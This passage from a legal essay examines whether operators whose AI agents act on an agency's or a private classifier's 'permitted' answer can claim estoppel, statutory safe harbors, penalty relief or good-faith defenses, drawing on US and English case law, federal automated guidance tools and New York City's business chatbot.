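The hotel would also have to address affirmative misconduct, and an unintended classifier error probably falls short of that. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security representative gave a woman wrong information and did not follow the agency's manual, and she missed out on benefits because she had not filed a written application. The Court held that this was not affirmative misconduct and that the manual had no legal force. An agency would be in a weaker position if it knew its classifier was wrongly answering "permitted" to a particular question and left it running. The hotel would still have to show a real loss. Under *Heckler*, giving up the extra revenue from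 a summer of unlawful pricing would not count, but a penalty on top of that revenue might.

The prediction that agencies would stop advising is harder to assess. It assumed that hundreds of thousands of employees could not all perform perfectly. An agency can test one classifier before releasing it and correct a mistake for everyone at once, so controlling the quality of advice should cost less. But an undetected mistake can reach everyone who asks. If each mistaken "permitted" answer obliged the agency to pay out money or abandon a tax, it might well withdraw the classifier. Giving up penalties against people who sincerely asked would cost it much less, so the prediction is a weaker objection to a defense that covers only penalties.

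Automation also weakens one argument for protecting people who rely on official advice. Jackson's farmer could not be expected to read the Federal Register, but an AI agent can search it in seconds. A court following *Merrill* could reasonably ask why the hotel's agent trusted a short answer when it could have checked the regulation itself. The hotel might reply that the agency offered the classifier so that agents would not each have to interpret the regulation. That reply is good if the regulation is ambiguous but poor if it plainly forbids the plan.

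### Legitimate expectation in England

English courts are more willing to hold public bodies to their promises. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a public body may not break a clear promise if doing so would be an abuse of power. In the leading case, *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority promised a group of severely disabled patients that Mardon House would be their home for life, but later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because it found no public interest strong enough to justify the unfairness of breaking it.

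The doctrine can also apply to general guidance. In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers argued that the tax authority had promised them, in a booklet, a more generous test of residence than the law required. The UK Supreme Court accepted that such a booklet could bind the authority, but most of the judges thought that this one, read properly, contained no such promise. A public body can be held to a statement only if it is clear and free of relevant qualifications, and anyone relying on an individual ruling must have disclosed the facts fully.

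English courts also will not generally make a public body do something it has no legal power to do. Richmond would therefore probably have lost in England too, since the statute itself denied him the money. The two systems differ most where the public body has a choice. If an English regulator could decide whether to seek a penalty, and its classifier had clearly answered "permitted" to a full description of the hotel's plan, the hotel would have a serious argument against the penalty, but none for continuing to use the feed. A prominent warning that nobody should rely on the classifier would probably defeat the argument against the penalty, because the answer would no longer be an unqualified assurance.

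### What federal agencies already run

American agencies were automating legal advice before language models could act as classifiers. *Automated Agencies* (2023), by the law professors Blank and Osofsky, examines the most developed systems, which they studied for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements in administrative procedure. One is Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, which matches a typed question to a topic and displays prepared text. By the service's count, Emma had answered more than 35 million inquiries. Another is the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant, which displays an answer after the user responds to a fixed series of questions. It receives over 2.5 million visits in a typical year.

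Agency staff had written and approved every response the two systems gave when Blank and Osofsky studied them, so the errors they found came mainly from simplification. They use "simplexity" to mean an official explanation that makes complex law look simple without simplifying the law itself. Their later chapter, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), reports that their research covered every federal agency between 2019 and 2023 and found extensive use of automated guidance. A language model that writes its own answers can simplify in the same way and also make mistakes that no official approved.

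Some answers mislead people even though every sentence in them is accurate. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma whether permanent residents can leave the United States for eight months. It answered that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. But an eight-month absence can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship, and the user would have learned this only by following a link and reading further. A classifier asked about only one rule could similarly mislead a hotel by answering "permitted" when a different rule forbids the plan.

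### The car salesman's MBA

Blank and Osofsky describe a hypothetical car salesman who wants to become a manager at his dealership. He plans to get an MBA and would like to deduct the cost from his taxable income. He opens the Interactive Tax Assistant and selects work-related education. One question is whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or employer. The dealership does not officially require its managers to have an MBA, so he answers "no". After a few more questions, the tool's answer is that the expenses are deductible.

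The law is much less certain. The IRS has often challenged deductions for MBA tuition in court, winning some cases and losing others. The tool did not mention this dispute, and its yes-or-no questions did not cover why he wanted the degree, so the result could have been wrong even if he answered every question honestly.

If a taxpayer claims a deduction based on an answer from the IRS's automated tool, the IRS can still reject the deduction in an audit and demand the tax, because courts have held that informal guidance cannot change the tax law. The IRS says taxpayers may rely on what it publishes in its weekly official bulletin, but it does not publish the tool's answers there.

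The IRS might also add a penalty for negligence. One defense is that the taxpayer had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but it must rest on an exclusive list of authorities, which includes statutes, regulations and court decisions but not the Interactive Tax Assistant. The salesman would do better to cite the court decisions that allowed other people's MBA deductions, but someone who used a free tool because he had no adviser is unlikely to know about them.

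If the deduction was unlawful, making him pay the tax puts him where he would have been with correct advice, except for any decisions he made because he expected the deduction. The penalty, however, punishes him for negligence even though he followed the agency's own instructions. The list that excludes the tool is in a Treasury regulation, so the Treasury could presumably add the tool without Congress.

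The tool can also produce something close to a false prohibition. Blank and Osofsky imagine parents asking whether their daughter's swimming scholarship is taxable. The university expects her to compete and attend fundraising events, so they answer that the whole scholarship is payment for required services, and the tool classifies it as taxable. But the IRS ruled in 1977 that an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the student would keep it even if she could not take part, for example because of injury. The tool's questions did not cover this condition. The parents may pay tax they do not owe, and a penalty defense would not help them.

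### What officials said about reliance

Blank and Osofsky held ten interviews in the fall of 2021 with officials from the IRS, the immigration service and the federal student aid office, and with staff of another agency that supports automated guidance projects. The officials were confident that the information in their automated guidance was correct because so many people had checked it. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". On this view, a user would at worst receive an accurate answer to a different question.

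Some officials believed that users did not rely on the tools, because they thought reliance begins only when a person files a form or takes some other official step. All the officials agreed that users had no legal right to rely on the answers. But the agencies promote these tools as the place to get answers, and the IRS has directed taxpayers to its assistant while its staff answered few phone calls (only 11% in 2021). It seems unrealistic to expect people to ask an agency a question, receive a direct answer and then not act on it.

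The officials also judged their tools mainly by whether users found them easy to use and how often the tools responded "I don't know". Neither measure shows whether an answer is legally correct, and the second can reward a tool for answering confidently when a question has no answer. No agency in the study published an archive of past answers, so if an answer changed, a user could not show what the tool had displayed earlier.

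Rules also change faster than agencies update their tools. Graedon, in a 2026 article in the University of North Carolina law school's magazine, reports on a talk in which Osofsky said that typically only two or three people in an agency build and maintain a tool that millions consult, and that news of a change in the law does not always reach them. The outdated form in Richmond was the same kind of failure.

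### New York City's business chatbot

New York City went further than the federal agencies in the study by letting a language model write answers. In October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams launched a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information" drawn from more than 2,000 of its web pages, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

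Reporters tested the chatbot a few months later. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it told users that a business may refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also could not state the minimum wage correctly, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its answers on vouchers and cash were false permits, and nothing suggests that the reporters had to trick the chatbot into giving them.

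The city kept the chatbot online after the errors became public (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, Associated Press). By April 2024 its page warned users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as "legal or professional advice". In January 2026 The Markup reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut down the chatbot, whose foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. His office had not yet set a date.

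A shopkeeper who was fined for refusing cash on the chatbot's advice would have had a poor chance of estopping the city. State law would govern the claim, and New York's courts are about as strict as the federal ones. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city enforce its zoning law against a Manhattan apartment tower even though the city had issued a building permit for it, which is a far more formal approval than a chatbot's reply.

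The shopkeeper's case would be stronger after newspapers exposed the errors, because the city then knew about them and left the chatbot running. But the warning would weaken the case by making it less reasonable to trust the answers. A government can therefore reduce its legal risk by adding a warning to a web page, without making any answer more accurate. This is at least honest if the warning is conspicuous, but it undermines the chatbot's purpose of saving small businesses from having to look up the law elsewhere.

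### Records, disclaimers and a possible penalty defense

ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) is a set of 20 recommendations based on Blank and Osofsky's study. Three of them deal with reliance:

- Paragraph 18 recommends that agencies let users obtain a written record of their exchange with the tool, stamped with the date and time.
- Paragraph 19 recommends that agencies consider whether, or when, good-faith reliance on the tool should be a defense against a penalty or other consequences, and announce their position prominently.
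- Paragraph 20 recommends that an agency that believes it may depart from the tool's answers, including when it imposes penalties, say so prominently, and repeat this in the written record.

Paragraph 18 is the most useful for an operator, because any reliance defense needs proof of what the agent asked and what answer it received. Before ACUS adopted the recommendation, the Interactive Tax Assistant gave taxpayers no record to download. Paragraph 19 recommends very little, since an agency can comply fully by considering a defense, rejecting it and announcing the rejection.

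Paragraph 20 may even leave users with less protection. A person who never saw a warning can at least argue that trusting the tool was reasonable, but that argument mostly disappears once every written record carries a notice that the agency may disagree with its own answer. The problem is particularly serious for AI agents, because a human may overlook a notice at the bottom of the page, while the operator's logs will show that the agent received it every time.

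Blank and Osofsky distinguish tools that give everyone the same statement from tools whose answers depend on facts the user enters. They would let users hold an agency to a uniform statement, provided that it does not conflict with formal law. This condition limits the proposal considerably, since it seems to exclude cases where the agency got a settled rule wrong. The proposal would help mainly where the law is unclear and the agency later changes its mind.

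For answers that depend on the user's facts, they propose only a defense against penalties. Such an answer is only as good as the information behind it, and a user could enter false facts to get a favorable one. For example, a taxpayer might ask about deducting equipment and ignore the requirement that it be for business use. They think the defense would remain workable despite such abuse because users would still have to prove their reliance was reasonable. Some agencies also require people to disclose what they relied on before using it as a defense.

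A classifier that assesses a described plan is among the tools that depend on facts the user supplies. Under this proposal, the hotel would escape the civil penalty if its agent had described the feed accurately and had no reason to doubt the answer. The agency could still order the hotel to stop using the feed. This division seems sensible for an agency's classifier. It avoids the constitutional objection in *Richmond*, because nobody takes money out of the Treasury, and it does not let a mistaken answer change what the law requires from then on.

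ACUS did not adopt the proposal to protect users from penalties. Graedon reports that some agencies have since improved their disclaimers and record-keeping, but that users still cannot rely on automated answers to avoid penalties after an audit. As of late 2026, no federal agency appears to have announced a general good-faith defense for people who followed its automated tool. Congress could create one. The majority in *Richmond* pointed out that Congress had already protected people who rely on certain official advice about securities, consumer credit and wages.

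## Safe harbors written into statute

Section 10 of the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, the wage law that the *Richmond* majority had in mind, gives more protection than any court has been willing to give. The section, now in the U.S. Code as *Reliance in future on administrative rulings, etc.*, frees an employer from all liability for unpaid minimum wages or overtime if it followed official written advice in good faith, even if a court later rejects that advice. Other laws offer less protection. Some create a presumption in favor of the person who asked, some remove only the penalties, and some only let a judge reduce the amount owed.

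### Complete defenses

Suppose the hotel reads in an official interpretation that it doesn't owe its night clerks overtime for hours they spend on call. It pays them nothing for those hours, and a court later decides that it owed them $40,000. Under section 10, the hotel still pays them nothing if it proves that it acted in good faith, relied on the interpretation, and conformed to it. For the main federal wage law, the interpretation must come from the Administrator of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division.

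A classifier's answer would probably not qualify today, even if the division ran the classifier, unless the Administrator had adopted its answers as official. The statute also covers an "administrative practice or enforcement policy" toward a class of employers. A hotel might argue that giving hundreds of hotels the same answer through a government classifier created such a practice, but that would be a new argument.

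The Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose what a loan costs, has a similar provision. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the provision protects lenders from civil liability for acts done in good faith that conform to an interpretation by an authorized bureau official or employee. Anyone may request an interpretation. If the bureau adopts one, it publishes the interpretation in the Federal Register and adds it to a public commentary, which is the only way it expects to issue official interpretations. A lender that follows the commentary keeps its protection for past acts even if a court later declares the interpretation invalid.

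Congress has already expanded whose guidance people can rely on under this provision. The early version quoted in *Jones v. Community Loan & Investment Corporation of Fulton County* covered only rules and interpretations by the Federal Reserve Board, which then administered the act. The later version quoted in *Hamilton v. Southern Discount Company* added interpretations and approvals by staff whom the Board had authorized to issue them. Adding a named classifier would be a larger expansion of the same kind.

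Both statutes protect only conduct that conforms to the official interpretation. A hotel that correctly follows an interpretation is safe even if the interpretation is wrong, but it has no defense if it relies on a classifier that misapplies a correct interpretation to the hotel's facts. Many false permits will presumably come from such misapplication. To cover them, a statute would have to protect reliance on the classifier's answer itself. Until then, a classifier can help operators by citing the official paragraph behind each "permitted" answer, since the statutes may already protect conduct that follows that paragraph.

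### A presumption that the act was lawful

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. A company that is unsure about a planned deal can ask the Justice Department for an opinion. A favorable opinion creates a rebuttable presumption that the deal complies with the act, which means a court must conclude that it does unless the other side proves otherwise.

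The Department of Justice's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Opinion Procedure* (1992) requires a company to be a party to a real deal and to request an opinion before it carries out the part in question. The company must hand over all relevant and material information, and a senior officer must certify that the disclosure is complete. The department then has 30 days to reply, but the period restarts if it asks for more information. Only a signed letter counts as clearance. The presumption of compliance still had the same wording in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

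This presumption seems to add very little legal protection. The other side can rebut it by a preponderance of the evidence, and a civil plaintiff normally has to meet that standard anyway. In a criminal case the prosecution must already prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In practice, the presumption probably helps because prosecutors rarely want to attack a deal they have approved. A legislature that wanted a presumption to protect operators would have to make it harder to rebut, for instance by requiring clear and convincing evidence.

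Even a stronger presumption might not help with a false permit. The department's opinion describes its "present enforcement policy", and a court may read the statute more strictly. If the court decides that the law forbade the deal, a presumption of compliance no longer helps the operator. Such a presumption therefore helps in close cases, while a complete defense also protects an operator whose act was clearly unlawful. A presumption that the operator took reasonable care would help more with a false permit, because an operator can take reasonable care and still break the law.

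Companies have made little use of the procedure. The Department of Justice's *Opinion Procedure Releases*, last updated in December 2024, lists 43 opinions since 1993, or fewer than 1.5 a year, and none from 2015 through 2019. The list covers only published opinions, so it may miss requests that companies withdrew. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, mentions that a company asking about a doubtful deal may in effect report itself, that the answer can come too late for a business decision, and that it binds only the Justice Department. A classifier would remove the delay, but a company might fear reporting itself to a government classifier just as much.

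In the 1990s Maine gave doctors in a few specialties a similar protection, letting them defend malpractice claims by showing that they had followed official clinical guidelines. Defendants appear to have used this defense very rarely. The safe harbor may still have worked, since a doctor who follows a guideline may never face a claim, but low use makes its effects hard to measure. It also suggests that legislators should not expect operators to quickly start consulting a classifier just because a statute protects those who do.

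### Relief from penalties only

Section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, added in 1988, requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from its own wrong advice, though the taxpayer still owes the tax. An IRS officer or employee must have given the advice in writing, in an official capacity, and in reply to a specific written request. The taxpayer must have relied on it reasonably and supplied adequate and accurate information.

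Section 6404(f) is close to the protection an operator would want when relying on an agency's classifier, but it covers only advice from an officer or employee. The car salesman who followed the Interactive Tax Assistant therefore probably could not use it. Congress could fix this by adding a few words about automated tools.

Requiring a formal exchange also favors people who have advisers. Cauble (2015) argues in *Detrimental Reliance on IRS Guidance* that the current rules harm unsophisticated taxpayers, because such taxpayers disproportionately get informal advice, such as answers over the phone, which protects them least. The IRS softens the rule somewhat by telling staff in its internal manual that a taxpayer who relied on IRS advice but misses the formal criteria may still escape a penalty by showing "ordinary business care and prudence". A free classifier whose answers gave everyone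 the same protection would reduce the advantage of having an adviser.

The EU AI Act gives AI developers a form of safe harbor through regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Under Article 57(12), as adopted in 2024, authorities may not fine a developer for breaching the act if the developer keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If another authority supervised the test and gave guidance on a different law, the developer also escapes fines under that law. But the developer remains liable for any damage the test does to third parties.

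### Mitigation

The weakest protection leaves the result to the judge. An American employer that underpays its workers normally owes them the missing wages plus an equal sum, called liquidated damages. Section 260, which follows the wage defense in the U.S. Code, lets a court reduce or cancel the extra sum if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe it was obeying the law. In the night clerks example, the hotel would owe between $40,000 and $80,000.

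An employer can ask for this relief without showing that it received advice from an official. A hotel that had consulted a good private classifier could offer the classifier's answer as part of its reasonable grounds, although a court might not accept it. Of the American provisions described here, this one could most easily cover classifiers without amendment.

The hotel that set its room rates with rivals' unpublished bookings can illustrate how the four kinds of protection differ, again with invented figures. In this example, its guests overpaid by $100,000, a court would triple this to $300,000 in damages, and the state would also seek a $50,000 civil penalty. The example also assumes that relief from penalties covers both the $50,000 and the punitive two-thirds of the damages, and that mitigation lets a judge reduce the same sums.

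| Protection | The hotel pays | The guests receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | $300,000 |
| Complete defense | $0 | $0 |
| Rebuttable presumption | $0, or $350,000 if rebutted | $0 or $300,000 |
| Relief from penalties only | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Mitigation | $100,000 to $350,000 | $100,000 to $300,000 |

Relief from penalties and mitigation both guarantee that the guests get back what they lost, but the hotel knows in advance what a wrong answer will cost only under relief from penalties. A rebuttable presumption is a poor compromise here because it produces a middle outcome only on average, and in any one case either the guests get nothing or the hotel pays everything.

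### A safe harbor for approved compliance systems

The closest proposal for AI comes from O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work of complying with regulations, such as testing products and filing reports, and they suggest that regulators could approve particular systems for this work. A firm that properly used an approved system might face fewer or less invasive inspections, or, if a regulator brought a case, get a rebuttable presumption that it had complied while using the system. Alternatively, a statute might treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block lawsuits for negligence.

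O'Keefe and Frazier are mainly concerned with regulating AI developers, but the idea also applies to an agent that consults a classifier. They also foresee compliance systems getting almost instant guidance from a regulator's AI. They cite a proposal by John Nay and Troy Paredes for "automated self-service preclearance", in which a government AI agent would approve a planned activity, ask for more information, refer a doubtful case to a human or raise concerns. Referral matters because a system that can only answer "permitted" or "forbidden" will have to guess in cases the law has not settled.

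The three suggested benefits differ greatly in who bears the harm from mistakes. Fewer inspections would not directly limit victims' claims, though regulators may discover some violations later. The presumption applies in enforcement actions, so private claims would probably continue as before. Conclusive evidence of reasonable care is much more drastic. If an approved classifier wrongly classified running the hotel's pool without a lifeguard as permitted, a guest injured there could not sue for negligence. The same rule might not protect the hotel from a claim over its room rates, because a claim under the pricing rule need not depend on how careful the hotel was.

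O'Keefe and Frazier attach several conditions. Firms that misled the system would get no protection. The system should resist manipulation, and regulators should be confident that it achieves the intended results in real use. They also want competition among vendors to keep one or two from charging excessive prices, and suggest that a regulator might start the scheme only if several vendors qualified.

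One weakness is that the scheme assumes regulators can tell a good compliance system from a bad one. The paper partly addresses this with a related proposal for "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once officials determine that a suitable system exists. The sample wording requires error rates of at most 1%, a price of at most $10,000 per evaluation, and a summary that humans can check. But O'Keefe and Frazier concede that it is hard to measure how much such systems would save, and even harder to predict what regulated firms would save in practice.

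If five approved classifiers compete for customers and all confer the same protection, operators will prefer the one that answers "permitted" most often. Competition between classifiers can lower prices for operators, but it harms everyone the rules protect if it makes the classifiers more lenient. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that their scheme resembles an earlier proposal for private regulators, which deals with this problem directly.

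### Protection in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards for the most advanced AI systems. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify them and audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm other people caused by misusing their models. The protection would not cover developers who were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Certified developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of their models and under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws.

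Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's calls, and intelligence has even more possible uses than a phone line, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable in some sense. He also objects that judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. He cites estimates that victims get only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with about 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

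That last comparison supports replacing lawsuits with a better way to compensate victims, but Ball's outline does not include a compensation fund. The victim could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may have no money or be impossible to find. Ball would reply that certification is meant to prevent the harm. He also offers weaker versions, in which the protection stops at a certain number of deaths or at $500 million in property damage, or is only a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care.

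To prevent a race to the bottom, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent private body's license, which would strip every developer it had certified of protection. A careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because both it and a careless rival certified by the same body could lose their safe harbor if the rival caused a disaster. The same rule could apply to classifiers, so that all of a classifier's users would lose protection if it answered "permitted" too freely. But the threat works only if operators believe it, and a commission might hesitate to expose most of an industry to lawsuits at once if it all used one classifier. Ball calls the mechanism "a blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct, so it would do little about a classifier that was slightly too lenient.

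The industry could also capture its own regulators, because much of the expertise is inside AI companies. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These precautions seem sensible, although they shrink an already small pool of experts.

His safe harbor would not protect the hotel, because it covers developers and the hotel is a customer. It probably would not protect a developer that ran the hotel's classifier either, because a user who asks an honest question and gets a wrong answer has not misused the classifier. A legislature could still use the licensing system to decide whose "permitted" answers count.

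### Withdrawal and model updates

Officials will sometimes discover that an answer is wrong before any court does, so a safe harbor needs rules for withdrawing the answer. Withdrawal can be prospective, so that earlier acts stay protected and later ones do not. Under Section 10, an employer keeps its defense for earlier acts even if the agency later changes or rescinds its ruling. If an agency withdrew its approval of the hotel's data feed on July 1, the hotel would still be protected for its June prices but not for any prices it set with the feed in July. Ball's outline does not specify whether developers would keep protection for harms that occurred before a revocation. If they did not, certification would offer much less certainty than it seems to.

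A published ruling stays the same until an official changes it, but a classifier's answer can change whenever the provider updates the model. Ball observes that AI developers already make almost weekly adjustments to their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Suppose the hotel's agent asks about the feed on June 1 and gets the answer "permitted". On June 20 the provider installs a new version, which would answer "forbidden" to the same description. The agent never asks again, and the hotel uses the feed through August 31.

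If every answer stays valid until someone withdraws it, the hotel is protected for all 92 days, even though the provider's current model would have returned "not permitted" for 73 of them. If every answer expires when the provider replaces the model version that produced it, the hotel is protected for only 19 days and may not know that anything has changed. Expiry would have been unreasonable when asking meant writing to an agency and waiting a month, but an AI agent can repeat its question after every update with almost no effort, provided that the provider announces updates.

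It might be better for the provider to run its stored questions through each new version before releasing it, and notify the operators whose answers would change. Protection would end a short, fixed time after the notice, long enough for the hotel to disconnect the feed. The provider would have to keep the descriptions that agents submit, which some operators will dislike.

A changed answer also does not prove that the old one was wrong, since the new version may be mistaken. The provider should therefore have a human review the changes before it withdraws anything. If an update reversed 1% of the 869 "permitted" answers in the earlier example, the reviewer would have only about nine to check.

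## Advice of counsel and reliance on private software or AI

Most of the protections described so far depend on a statement from the government. An operator whose agent asked only a private classifier has no such statement, so it would have to argue from the rules on private advice. Courts developed those rules for people who relied on lawyers, accountants and tax software. In 2025 and 2026, a few courts and tribunals began to deal with people who had relied on AI.

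### How a lawyer's advice protects

A lawyer's mistaken advice does not make an unlawful act lawful. But many crimes require a guilty state of mind, and someone who sincerely followed a lawyer's advice may not have had one. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized this in *Williamson v. United States* (1908) for crimes that involve "willful and unlawful intent".

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.11 Advice of Counsel* treats an attorney's advice as evidence about intent, not as a separate defense. The prosecution must prove unlawful intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and it has not done so if the defendant told an attorney all the material facts before acting, received advice on the specific course of conduct, and reasonably followed that advice in good faith.

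The advice-of-counsel defense is in one respect easier for a defendant than the defense of relying on an official. The defendant needs only enough evidence to put the question before the jury, and the prosecution still has to prove intent. A defendant who claims to have relied on an official has to prove that defense, at least under the Ninth Circuit's instruction.

The protection is also much narrower, because a private lawyer's mistake, unlike an official's, matters only for what it shows about the client's state of mind. Suppose the invented rule against pricing with rivals' non-public data makes a willful violation a crime, and adds a civil penalty and damages for any violation at all. If the hotel's lawyer wrongly approved the data feed, the lawyer's letter could save the hotel from a conviction, but it would not affect the penalty or the damages, which don't depend on intent. If the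 crime were instead one of strict liability or general intent, the letter would not prevent a conviction either. The Supreme Court of California noted the limit on general intent in *Chacon*, and Florida has the same one, according to Hornsby's *Advice of Counsel Defense*, a law firm's guide.

### What the client must have done

Courts and lawyers word the conditions slightly differently. A Justice Department brief requires "a competent lawyer" and a client who believed the advice was correct. According to Morvillo Abramowitz (2018), the judge in the trial of a defendant named Scully told jurors that Scully had to produce evidence that he sought the advice before committing any of the crimes and gave his lawyer all the facts.

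The advice must also cover the act in question. Bradley's *The defense of involvement — as opposed to advice — of counsel* (2024) describes two defendants who tried to rely on the mere presence of lawyers: Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Donald Trump. The judge in Bankman-Fried's case barred his evidence on all but one topic, out of concern that jurors might think lawyers' involvement in one part of a business entitled him to assume that another part was lawful. Bankman-Fried could not recall discussing one issue with counsel, and the judge remarked that he "could not have taken comfort in conversations he never had". The judge in a criminal case against Trump rejected a similar argument entirely.

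An operator could easily make the same mistake with a classifier. Pricing software might come with a built-in classifier that screens some of an agent's plans. The hotel could not use the classifier's presence to show that it believed the feed was lawful unless its agent had asked the classifier about the feed.

Seeking a lawyer's advice does not prove innocence either. Bloomberg Government's *Advice of Counsel Safe Harbor Has Limits* (2025), which comments on a Second Circuit decision, points out that a client who seeks advice may still know that the plan is potentially fraudulent. Asking can even suggest that the client suspected a problem.

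Finally, the adviser should have no stake in the answer. The US Tax Court has long treated reliance as unreasonable if the taxpayer knew, or should have known, that the adviser had a conflict of interest, as the promoter of a tax shelter does. The hotel's reliance on a classifier would be open to the same objection if the vendor that sold it the feed also ran the classifier.

### Whether a model can be the adviser

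The Ninth Circuit allows judges to adapt its advice-of-counsel jury instruction for defendants who relied on an accountant or a tax return preparer, so the adviser need not be a lawyer. Most American states do not require return preparers to be licensed. An operator could argue that a well-tested classifier is at least as competent as an unlicensed preparer.

The prosecution could reply that a preparer is a person, so both sides can question them in court and the government can penalize them for bad work. This difference matters less for proving what the adviser said, since a log records the exchange more accurately than a preparer would remember it. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether a model can take the adviser's place.

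The hotel might not need to win that argument. A lawyer's advice matters only as evidence of good faith, and other evidence can also show good faith. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who sincerely misunderstand their duties under the tax law do not violate it willfully, even if their misunderstanding is unreasonable. In a prosecution for a crime that requires this kind of willfulness, a private classifier's "permitted" answer would be relevant evidence of what the defendant believed, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it. Courts read "willfully" this way mainly for tax crimes and a few other technical offenses.

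A person must still have held the belief. If a hotel manager knew what was in the feed, read the classifier's answer and then approved the plan, the answer helps explain the manager's state of mind. If only the agent saw the answer, no human at the hotel believed anything because of it. In that case, the hotel would do better to argue that nobody there formed a guilty intent.

### Taxpayers who blamed their software

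The most useful American decisions on private software concern tax returns. A taxpayer who substantially understates the tax owed normally faces a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, though the tax remains due. Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause*, explains that this exception depends on the taxpayer's conduct, not on the legal authorities supporting the return. That makes it more promising for users of software than the "reasonable basis" defense, which is limited to a closed list of authorities.

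Taxpayers who blame their software still usually lose. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010) quotes the decision in *Lam v. Commissioner*, which involved a couple who had misused TurboTax. Ms. Lam compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury Secretary, who had also made mistakes on his taxes while using the program. The court upheld the penalty, repeating a line from an earlier case that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer Cannot Blame Software* reports that the court used the same line in 2017 against a taxpayer named Bulakites, who had also failed to document a deduction for past losses.

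The quoted line does not cover the typical false "permitted" answer, where the agent describes its plan accurately and the classifier makes the mistake. In *Lam*, the court stressed that no flaw in TurboTax had caused the errors. The line would defeat the hotel's defense only if its agent had left out the rivals' bookings.

Blaming the software itself has also failed, though for a different reason. Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* concerns the Busches, who overstated their mortgage interest deduction and said that a feature or limitation of their program had kept them from noticing. The court agreed that not every honest mistake deserves a penalty, but it upheld theirs because they had not reviewed the return. The lesson for an operator is fairly clear: it should at least check the description its agent sent to the classifier, since the operator knows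 its own business better than any classifier does.

Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney at a national laboratory, is the exception. His wife received interest from a trust, reported on a form the couple had never seen. He bought a more sophisticated version of his tax program to handle it and entered the trust's name and number correctly. But he made an error typing the rest, so the return omitted the amount of interest. He ran the program's checks, which did not catch the error. The IRS calculated $9,297 in additional tax and a penalty of $1,859. In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), Judge Armen canceled the penalty, reasoning that an isolated transcription error is consistent with good faith and that Olsen had made a serious effort to get his return right.

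Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, criticizes the decision for wrongly approving "the TurboTax defense". That label seems too broad, because the judge excused Olsen's own typing error and did not decide whether a taxpayer may trust a program's view of the law. The decision also came from a simplified procedure and cannot serve as precedent. The closest parallel would be an agent that made one slip in an otherwise careful description, and its operator might get some leniency on penalties.

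### Taxpayers who relied on a professional

The Tax Court is more generous to people who relied on a human professional. Since *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), it has applied a three-part test, which requires that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance, that the taxpayer provided the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

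Hiring a professional does not by itself protect a taxpayer from penalties. In *Ataya v. Commissioner* (2025), the court upheld penalties against taxpayers whose records were inadequate and whose reliance on return preparers did not meet the requirements, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*. But in *George v. Commissioner* (2026), the court accepted a taxpayer's reliance on the consulting firm alliantgroup for a research tax credit. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026) describes the credit as legally arcane, and the opinion is 86 pages long, so a taxpayer can hardly be expected to second-guess an expert on it.

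The adviser can be the taxpayer's spouse. Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Tax Court excused Mrs. Janangelo from penalties on joint returns that her husband had prepared. He was a tax professional employed by the IRS, and every disputed deduction came from his activities. Because he had a personal stake in the returns, the court seems to have given more weight to what she could reasonably have known than to his independence. That approach would help a hotel that could not tell its classifier was biased.

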